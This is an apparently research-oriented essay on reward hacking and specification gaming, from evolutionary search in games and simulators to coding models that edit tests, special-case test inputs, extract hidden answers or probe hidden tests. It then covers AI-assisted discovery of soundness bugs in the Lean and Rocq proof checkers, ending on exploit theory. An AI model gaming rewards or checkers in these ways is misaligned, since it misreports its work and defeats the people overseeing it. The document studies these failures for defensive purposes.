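The search could change only the network's parameters, and the only reward was the game's score. One run found a bug in Q*bert. The network finishes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why this happens. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that the previous best score was about 24,000. It adds that the developers of another version of Q*bert had not known about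 the bug either, after decades of play.

In another trick the search found, the network waits at the edge until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off. The enemy follows and dies, and killing it earns enough points to regain the lost life, so the network can repeat this indefinitely. A person who wants to reach the next level has little reason to try it.

### Simulated physics

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design software that controls the braking of aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search rewarded software that put less stress on the plane and pilot. Lehman and colleagues report that it found nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. These solutions created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the landing was recorded as perfectly gentle. BCF's checker and Lean's runtime had the same type of bug.

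Lehman and colleagues give many similar examples:

| Case | What the search varied | What it rewarded | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims's virtual creatures | Bodies and control networks | Swimming | Calculation errors that built up when a creature twitched small body parts quickly, giving it free energy |
| Nick Cheney's soft robots | Body shapes | Moving along the ground | Long time steps for small bodies, which let them sink into the ground before the simulator pushed them out |
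| Robots in the video game NERO | Control networks | Getting past walls | A bug in the game engine that let a wiggling robot walk up a wall |
| A tic-tac-toe player for an infinite board | A network that chose moves | Winning matches | Opponents that ran out of memory when they enlarged their boards to include a very distant move |

In all these cases the software did something its developers had not intended. Lehman and colleagues separate them from cases where the software works correctly but the researcher has rewarded the wrong thing. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and the simulator calculated the fall correctly. In a proof assistant, a soundness bug is like Feldt's overflow, while a correct proof of the wrong statement is like Sims's mistake.

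### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The search varied the 1.6 million parameters of a network that controlled the agents. Hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers got the opposite score. Any agent that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points. Agents earned no points for using the boxes or ramps.

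After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the area before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage.

But after 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, and a box that an agent had grabbed moved with it. The rules had allowed this from the start, but the seekers apparently didn't use it for some 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Someone who stopped training at 300 million games would have seen no sign of a problem. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

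### Patient people

People find very obscure game glitches without machine learning. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as quickly as possible, and other glitch hunters often play in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. An emulator can advance the game one frame at a time, display the console's memory, and save the game's exact state. A player can then try a jump hundreds of times with slightly different inputs, reloading the saved state after each failure.

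Super Mario 64 (1996) stores Mario's position precisely, but the code that checks for ground under him first converts the position to a 16-bit whole number, which is the same for places 65,536 units apart. Every level therefore has invisible copies of itself far outside its walls, and Mario can land on them if he moves fast enough. In a 2016 video, the player pannenkoek2012 used these copies to collect a star almost without pressing the jump button, after having Mario build up speed for about twelve hours.

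The game's other players had the same code but no reason to make Mario run for twelve hours. Pannenkoek2012 had an unusual goal, unlimited retries and a good understanding of how the code handled positions, and he didn't need millions of random attempts. An AI agent told to prove False and given a proof checker's source code is in much the same situation.

### How the strength of the search matters

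Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) tested whether stronger agents exploit a faulty reward more. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments (road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on each, and measured the agents' performance on the intended reward. They defined an agent's optimization power as the range of behaviours its training could search, which depends on network size, the amount of training, and how finely the agent can observe and act. They mostly varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

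In one traffic task, Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The many cars on the motorway never had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

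Stronger agents did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the change was abrupt, at a particular network size. In such cases, tests on smaller networks would have given little or no warning. If AI provers behave the same way, the fact that one prover has not been seen exploiting a soundness bug is weak evidence that its successor won't.

A reward can also be wrong because it is a learned estimate. Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when the chatbot is trained too hard against the reward model. Since human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They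 trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimized against a proxy, and tracked the gold reward.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. To measure the amount of optimization they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. They found that the gold reward R followed these formulas:

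- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first formula rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. At n = 60,000 it has fallen only to 1.16, and it returns to zero, the original model's score, at about 200 billion answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. This is a much better test than fitting a curve afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in d fit about as well.

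More preference data makes the proxy harder to over-optimize, but only slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the useful amount of optimization therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to about 90 billion. The paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, fitted this rule closely.

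A learned reward is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so results get worse gradually as search increases. A kernel with a soundness bug is exactly right except on the inputs that trigger the bug. Nothing goes wrong until a search hits one of those inputs, and then the search can prove anything. This is closer to the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues saw than to Gao's smooth curve.

The two studies also differ on whether larger models over-optimize more. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. But they tried only these two sizes, and their reward had no loophole that a model could suddenly discover.

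### Language models

Since 2025 the clearest measurements of reward hacking have come from language models that write code. It is usually hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is an honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this problem by changing the tests in coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that required f(2) to be 4 might now require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both. The model is told to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong. Passing the tests therefore requires cheating, just as getting a proof of False accepted requires exploiting a fault or a bad axiom.

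GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from large software projects, and on 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others, including GPT-5, also wrote programs that recognized the test inputs, counted how often the test had called them, or returned an object that tests as equal to anything it is compared with.

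The conditions made a large difference:

- **Instructions:** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. For OpenAI's o3, the strictest instructions still left a rate of 33%.
- **A way out:** When models could flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
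- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but also made models worse at the ordinary tasks. Making them read-only stopped models from editing them but not from recognizing the inputs.

The last of these measures is unlikely to help developers of AI provers much. The kernel is already read-only, since a prover normally can't edit it, but it is public and the prover has to receive its verdicts.

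METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has seen the same behaviour in its own work. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. METR had tried out the tasks on people and earlier AI agents to make them hard to cheat on, but newer models still found loopholes that these testers had not exposed. Mathlib's clean record similarly gives little protection against a new prover.

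*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports several more figures. When METR tested different instructions, the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time. Adding "please do not reward hack" lowered this to 70%, but asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. METR also found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had looked up a known solution. Unlike the rates from ImpossibleBench, that figure depends on the auditor's judgement.

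The most striking numbers come from METR (2026), in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it can complete half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

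| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The gap suggests that a high score means little when nobody has checked how the model got it. An AI prover's pass rate has the same weakness if the developers look only at whether the checker accepted each proof.

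### Searches that found no exploit

Most of the game and simulator cases come from a collection of successes, so they don't show that a strong search reliably finds whatever fault exists. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 of the best. Researchers had little reason to submit a story about a search that found no bugs. The collection shows that such exploits happen in many kinds of software, but not how often.

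Several of the studies do report how often no exploit occurred:

| Study | Cases | Share with no exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | Three long training runs on Q*bert | 2 of 3 never used the blinking-platform bug |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | The network that found the bug, in 30 test games | 22 of 30 scored low |
| Pan and colleagues | Nine faulty rewards | 4 of 9 showed no fall in true reward |
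| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 on one-off SWE-bench tasks | 24% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 on one-off LiveCodeBench tasks | 97% |
| Rogero, citing Anthropic | 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a benchmark's answers | 16 of 18 failed |

A single run does not reliably find exploits, and some searches got stuck before they reached anything interesting. In the Atari game Seaquest, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' networks learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. In the hide-and-seek experiment, training with small batches of data never converged, and less varied environments produced fewer of the later strategies.

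Repetition can make up for an unreliable search, as it did in Heelan's test of o3, but three runs are too few to show how much repetition is needed. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Even three failures would not have ruled out a rate of 60%.

The denominators are also biased, in both directions. ImpossibleBench and Pan's environments contain a loophole by design, so their rates don't show how often a search succeeds in software that may have none. But exploits often go unreported. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers tend to treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the paper. Pan and colleagues list Riverraid among the cases without misalignment, yet some of their agents earned a high reward there by exploiting a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator keeps running, which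 let them stay alive without shooting.

It is also unsettled whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor found they generally do, except for GPT models, and that Zhong and colleagues found they do, except for Claude models. Rogero also notes that results on another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite. Developers therefore can't assume that the next prover will be safer or more dangerous than the last.

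### How a proof checker differs

A program can pass a test suite without doing its job if it recognizes the limited set of inputs being tested. A prover can't pass a kernel's check this way, because the kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement for every case it covers. The prover can cheat only if the kernel doesn't follow its own rules, the statement is wrong, or something outside the kernel fails.

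The kernel's written logic also settles what counts as cheating, because it either permits a proof step or doesn't. Two people who disagree about a proof can check the disputed step against the logic to see who is right. METR had to judge whether each suspicious run broke the spirit of the task, and no written rule determines whether luring an enemy off the edge in Q*bert is a bug or good play.

A kernel also gives a search less feedback to build on. A simulated creature that twitched slightly presumably swam slightly faster, so the search could improve by favoring more twitching. When a kernel rejects a proof, the rejection doesn't show whether the attempt was close to working.

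A small kernel is easier to review, but it can still contain bugs that go unnoticed for years. Atari cartridges of Q*bert's era held only a few kilobytes, far less than the compiled code of Lean's kernel, yet a bug in Q*bert went unnoticed for decades. It was found only when a search was rewarded for continuing to play after the first level ended. AI systems have since found soundness bugs in the kernels of both Lean and Rocq.

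## Soundness bugs that AI systems found in Rocq and Lean

People found soundness bugs in proof assistants long before AI systems did. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a 2026 Machine Logic blog post about a bug in Lean, acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

Rocq's developers publish a list of its critical bugs and credit whoever found each one. Before 2026, most of the people credited were Rocq developers or expert users. The list grew by about one bug a year, according to the computer scientist Tristan Stérin.

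### Seven proofs of False in three days

In March 2026 Stérin set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in Rocq, in Lean, and in two independent checkers for Lean. One of these was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The other was Carneiro's Lean4Lean. The model had tips from experts and worked for about 72 hours. Stérin reported these results:

| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
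| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

If each of the seven Rocq proofs used a different bug, the model found about as many bugs in three days as Rocq's list had gained in seven years. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because probably few of the people on that list spent three days only trying to prove False.

The table doesn't reliably show which system is safer, because the tips for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean. A precise tip can make a flaw much easier to find. In Heelan's tests, for example, o3 found the Linux flaw much less often when it had more code to search.

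The failure to find a soundness bug in Lean's kernel was weak evidence that the kernel had none. A capable model with expert help had searched for about three days and missed a bug that became public soon afterward, in July. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, a security advisory, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as vulnerable.

### Lean's summer

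On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference. Lean lets users declare a constant and hide its value. The kernel already checked that the value of a definition or theorem contained no free variables, which are variables that nothing in the expression introduces, but it did not do this check for hidden values. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug.

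Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance and which contained no `sorry`. The conjecture, which is almost a century old, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had attacked lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2 that day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes much of what they wrote about it afterwards.

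This second bug was more serious, since it worked even through comparator. It has an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844* records. An attacker could use it with every kernel check switched on, and the resulting proof of False depended on no axioms. VulnCheck rates it as medium, at 6.8, with high damage to integrity and none to confidentiality or availability.

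Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August, and its release notes list twelve changes to the kernel (Lean, 2026). The developers class five of these as fixes for soundness bugs and a sixth as a possible fix for one. Two of the five were the July fixes, and the other three were new.

The last batch came on 14 September with Lean 4.34.0. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, two through faults in the kernel and one through a fault in the runtime. Lean (2026) describes the repairs.

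| Fixed in 2026 | Number | Finder | Fault | Way in | What accepted the bad proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | #14484 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden values could contain free variables | Metaprogram in the kernel's process | Lean's kernel, but not through comparator |
| 28 July | #14576 | Ramana Kumar, with an AI model; Kiran Gopinathan reported it | Kernel did not check some arguments of nested types | Metaprogram that submits a declaration directly; survives export | Lean's kernel, even through comparator; Lean4Lean; an older nanoda, through a second bug |
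| 10 August | #14609 | Not named | Fault in the module system | Metaprogram in the kernel's process | Lean's kernel, but not through comparator |
| 10 August | #14613 | Not named | Kernel failed to recognise some propositions as propositions | Survives export | Lean's kernel, even through comparator |
| 10 August | #14616 | Not named | A user's names could clash with names the kernel makes up | Metaprogram in the kernel's process | Lean's kernel, but not through comparator |
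| 14 September | #14806 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | A cache treated a non-transitive test as transitive | Specially built input; survives export | Lean's kernel, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | #14807 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | A test answered "no" where it should have rejected the term | Specially built input; survives export | Lean's kernel and nanoda, but probably not Lean4Lean |
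| 14 September | #14838 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | A 32-bit counter could overflow | Specially built input, on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory | Lean's kernel |

(Lean's developers number reports and fixes in one series. The first two numbers are reports and the others are fixes.)

The developers fixed eight soundness bugs in under eight weeks, and AI models helped find at least five of them. The release notes list no finder for the three new ones in August, and the developers may have found those themselves while reviewing the kernel after the Collatz affair.

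At least four of the eight bugs survive export, so someone who rechecks the exported proof file in a separate process can still accept a false theorem. None of the eight matters much to a mathematician who compiles their own source code. For example, the front end rejects the malformed declaration behind #14576, and the September bugs all needed deliberately constructed input.

### Arguments that the kernel never checked

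The Collatz bug involved nested inductive types, which had already caused problems in Lean 4's kernel. A tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees is one such type.

1. The kernel doesn't reason about "list of trees" directly. It makes its own copy of the list type, specialised to trees, and checks the tree type and the copy together.
2. Containers can have further parameters. Suppose someone defines a kind of list that also carries a label, and that none of the list's constructors mentions the label. The Lean developers call this a phantom parameter.
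3. When the kernel makes its specialised copy of the labelled list, the label has no place in it and disappears.
4. The kernel checks the copy, finds nothing wrong, and accepts the tree type. It has never looked at the label.

An author could put any expression in place of the label, even an ill-typed one. That expression then became part of an accepted definition, and later steps treated it as well typed. As an earlier example showed, False is easy to derive once a kernel accepts a value of one type where it requires another. The fix was to check the arguments before discarding them.

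Kumar's proof used the unchecked place for an expression that takes a field out of a record. The expression named one record type but was applied to a value of another. Lean's kernel missed the mismatch because it did not check that place. Nanoda did check it, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof had a separate bug and did not check the name of the record type. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean. Lean4Lean failed because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's.

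The developers added a test to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same files. On Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries now reject the bad proof, including the current official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. The entries that still accept it include an old official kernel, version 4.28.0, and a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file.

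### A cache that changed the answers

Lean's equality test is not transitive, so it may accept a = b and b = c but not a = c. On its own, this only makes Lean reject some valid proofs.

The kernel makes a great many comparisons, so it recorded the successful ones by grouping equal terms. After it accepted a = b and b = c, it put all three terms in one group, and it could then use the record to accept a = c without running the equality test. If it had compared a and c earlier, the test would have returned "no". Neither result would be unsound by itself, since a really does equal c, but the result of comparing the same two terms could now depend on what the kernel had compared before.

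This became a soundness bug because two parts of one construction relied on the same question.

1. Whenever a user defines a type, the kernel generates its eliminator. The eliminator has a type, which lists what the user must supply for each constructor, and a computation rule, which determines the result for a value built with that constructor.
2. If a constructor takes an earlier value of the same type, the user supplies a function that expects, among its arguments, the result already obtained for the earlier value. This is the induction hypothesis.
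3. Whether a constructor does take such a value can depend on an equality test.
4. In the crafted input, the kernel got "yes" when it wrote the eliminator's type and "no" when it wrote the computation rule. So the type called for a function of four arguments, and the rule supplied three.

The eliminator then returned an unfinished function where its type required a finished result, and an OpenAI agent used this mismatch to derive False in two ways. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the Arena's version of one exploit, shows that the fault was present in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. Most checkers that build the eliminator themselves detected a problem with the definition.

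The new cache stores only the exact pairs that the kernel has compared, so its results no longer depend on the order of the queries. The developers also made the kernel check the eliminators it generates, which it had previously accepted without checking, to confirm that each computation rule gives a result of the expected type.

A blind fuzzer would have struggled to find this bug, because it would have needed three terms with an unusual relationship and a data type in which the order of two comparisons matters. Someone reading the source code has an easier start, because grouping equal terms makes sense only if equality is transitive, and according to Lean's documentation, its equality test isn't.

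### A stuck question that counted as "no"

In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, so users must not be able to extract data from a proof. Suppose one proof of a proposition contained the value `true` and another contained `false`. Because the two proofs are equal, extracting their contents would make `true` equal `false`, and `False` would follow in a few steps.

The kernel therefore checks whether a value's type is a proposition before it lets a term extract a field from that value. It does this by computing the type's own type, which should reduce either to Prop or to one of the universes that contain ordinary data types. If the result is Prop, the type is a proposition and the kernel applies its restrictions. If the result is one of the other universes, the term can extract any field.

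For some strange terms, the computation got stuck and reached neither. The old code then treated the type as if it were not a proposition, so the kernel skipped the restrictions. The kernel now rejects these terms. The developers also had to fix a copy of the old check in another file.

Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, which weakens the assumption that two checkers will have different bugs. The August fix #14613 addressed a similar problem, in which the kernel had an expression that can simplify to Prop but failed to recognise it as Prop.

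### The runtime and the arithmetic library

The third of Selsam's bugs was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count falls to zero. The count had 32 bits, so enough references would make it wrap around, and the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. The developers have made the counter stick when it overflows, so that the runtime never frees the object.

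They also changed the rules for big-number arithmetic, which the kernel leaves to GMP, a widely used library. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases. A new 128 MB limit on the size of a number prevents a short proof from making the kernel compute a number that takes up many gigabytes.

### Did the models look for bugs or stumble on them?

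Finding a bug on request shows that a model can find bugs, but not how it will behave when asked for an ordinary proof. Developers who train AI provers need to know both.

Stérin told Claude to look for proofs of False. Lean's developers credit Selsam's three finds to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search too, and the agent that produced two exploits from the cache fault almost certainly did so deliberately. Trail of Bits, by contrast, was testing GPT-5.6 on code review when the model found a fault in the function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. That mismatch is enough to prove False with `native_decide`, which trusts the compiler, and the firm used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm says clearly that this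 isn't a kernel bug, and listing the proof's axioms shows that it trusts the compiler.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is still the best-documented case of an AI system finding a fault in a proof checker by accident. In 2025, Lean accepted some of the prover's proofs that relied on Lean's faulty handling of `apply?`. The developers had not told the prover to look for faults in Lean; they wanted proofs of theorems and measured success by whether the checker accepted them.

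Unlike the faults in the table, that one was in the front end, and ordinary source text with a standard tactic could trigger it. A prover that imitates human proofs produces such text all the time, so it can easily hit a fault of this kind by chance, and training or repeated search then turns the accident into an exploit. To reach #14576 or the cache bug, a prover would first have to stop writing normal proofs and build declarations by metaprogram. An environment that lets the prover fill in only the body of a fixed theorem, with a fixed list of tactics, would presumably have kept it from reaching any of the eight faults.

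Listing the axioms would have exposed DeepSeek's gaps, but not Kumar's disproof.

The published accounts establish that Kumar had AI assistance, but not what he asked the AI to do. He may have asked for a soundness bug and then used it to construct a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, or he may have asked for a disproof and received one that exploited a bug. The first is more likely. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, an essay by two people who work with formal proofs, describes Kumar as having found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company. The company relies on Candle, a proof checker that Kumar and others have proved correct, so he had a good reason to want a striking failure in a checker without such a proof.

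The proof's construction also fits this. The unchecked place contains exactly the kind of expression that the old nanoda would accept, which a model that only had to satisfy Lean's kernel would not have needed. This isn't decisive, because a model that had to satisfy both checkers would have had reason to find such an expression whatever the request was. Kumar thinks it a coincidence that the nanoda bug had become public only days before, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests the timing could instead be because models strong enough to find this bug had just become available.

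Max, who co-wrote the essay, raises the same question about OpenAI. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff deliberately searched for every bug they reported, or whether some first appeared as reward hacking during training. If even one did, an AI prover has already reached a kernel bug while it was supposed to be doing something else. Nobody appears to have reported such a case so far. The phrase "adversarial testing" suggests a deliberate search, though it may describe how OpenAI isolated a bug and not how the bug first came up.

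Max has bet his co-author Thomas $256 that, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes them at least 48 hours to recognise as flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The Collatz disproof would not have qualified, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

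Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he is betting that people will notice. An exploit has to do something odd somewhere, and Lean has many ways to inspect a proof. For example, the front end immediately rejects the bad declaration from the Collatz proof if you write it back out as source code, and a program could do this for every declaration in a suspect proof. This is a good argument for a proof of moderate size that people already distrust. In the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, the odd declaration would be one among a huge number, and inspection would have to be automatic from the start. Thomas worries about this too. He thinks people can audit a small exploit in a small package, but he calls one in a large package a "completely different story".

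### Do people really never trigger these bugs?

The claim that human users never trigger soundness bugs is too strong if taken literally. Besides the cases on Rocq's list, people got Lean to accept a false theorem several times before the summer of 2026.

In October 2023, *soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) presented a proof of False for which Lean listed no axioms. Lean can hand certain calculations to compiled code, and the list of axioms should show when a proof relies on this, but in this case it did not. Carneiro wrote a program that returns a random answer and had Lean confirm first that the answer was false and then that it was true. Each confirmation succeeds half the time, so the proof works about one time in four, and he advised readers to rerun it until it worked. He proposed making the operation an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

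Irving (2025) reported in October that compiled Lean code gave the value 1 for 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The kernel had the right value, so `native_decide` could prove False. Henrik Böving posted a fix less than five hours later.

In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026), James Hanson used a metaprogram to send the kernel a number stored in a malformed way. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory results when comparing it with another number, which let Hanson produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that listed a single, standard axiom. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. Comparator caught it because it writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one. SafeVerify's maintainer had a fix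 ready within six hours.

Hanson wasn't sure that this counted as a soundness bug, since he had deliberately sent the kernel malformed input. Böving thought that the everyday version of Lean is a fast path that assumes a well-intentioned user, and that hostile proofs should go to a separate checker.

Carneiro and Hanson found their bugs while probing the system, and Carneiro found another in 2025 while trying to prove parts of a checker correct. For Lean's kernel, the claim that human users never trigger soundness bugs therefore holds up fairly well if it refers to people doing ordinary mathematics. The claim is weaker outside the kernel. Programmers constantly use the number in Irving's example, so someone verifying ordinary code with `native_decide` could easily have hit that bug by accident.

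There is less reason to be confident that Rocq users never trigger soundness bugs in normal work. The people who found the bugs on Rocq's list include expert users as well as developers, and some of them may have hit a bug that way.

Few people could break a kernel, and most of them had other things to do. In the January discussion, Böving thought that exploits like Hanson's were almost certainly possible through Lean's compiled proof files. He suspected that nobody had produced one only because too few people in the community had both the skill and the motivation. Vlad Tsyrklevich, another participant, asked why anyone except the AI companies should care whether somebody can fool a Lean checker. By the autumn, more people were interested, because AI companies were announcing that they had proved famous theorems, relying on Lean proofs too long for anyone to read.

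AI models make the skill needed to find soundness bugs easy to obtain, and whoever writes the instructions or designs the reward directs the models to look for them. Some of the summer's bugs were probably found because the Collatz affair led many more people, and their models, to examine the same 8,000 lines. That extra attention can't explain the discovery of the Collatz bug itself, which was in every earlier release of Lean 4 and had been missed by people who knew the kernel well.

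## Weird machines and how an input drives a checker into unintended states

Each of these exploits began with an input that the checker's developers had not planned for. The checkers then mostly applied their ordinary rules to whatever the input had left behind. Security researchers had studied the same pattern for years in other software. They call the result a weird machine, an unintended computer that an attacker can program once an input has put software in a state its designers did not foresee. Dartmouth's reading list *What are Weird Machines?* dates the term to a 2009 talk.

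### Exploits as programs

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the code that manages a program's memory. In one well-known design, each block of memory has a header, and the headers link the free blocks into a list. Suppose a bug lets an attacker's input run past the end of its block and overwrite the next block's header. When the program later frees the damaged block, the memory manager updates its list by copying a number from the header to an address that it also reads from the header. The attacker wrote both, so they can store four bytes of their choice at an address of their choice. The memory manager itself has no bug, and it runs its normal code on the corrupted header.

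Exploit writers treat this as one instruction of a strange computer, and a full exploit combines several. Bratus and colleagues divide the work into finding places where inputs can alter the program's state, turning the effects into dependable operations, and combining those operations into a program. They regard the finished exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people had thought impossible. A proof of False shows the same about a proof checker, and anyone with the same version can run it.

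### States that nobody intended

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), makes the idea precise. A developer has an intended machine in mind, with definite states and rules for moving between them, and writes a program that imitates it on a real computer. The computer's own states then fall into three groups:

- Sane states each correspond to a state of the intended machine.
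- Transitory states occur briefly while the program moves from one sane state to another, and always lead to the intended one.
- Weird states are all the others.

Consider a station turnstile whose program stores a single number in one byte. The designers intended two states, 0 for locked and 1 for paid, and they want nobody to get through without paying. The turnstile accepts three inputs:

| Input | What the program does |
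|---|---|
| Pay | If the number is 0, charges the card and changes the number to 1. Otherwise refuses the card. |
| Push | If the number is 0, keeps the bar locked. Otherwise lets one person through and subtracts 1. |
| Cancel | Subtracts 1 and asks the bank to refund any unused payment. |

The code for Cancel should first check that the number is 1, but it doesn't. If someone presses Cancel while the turnstile is locked, the number wraps round from 0 to 255. The bank finds nothing to refund and the bar doesn't move, so nobody notices. But the code for Push checks only whether the number is 0, so it will now let 255 people through free.

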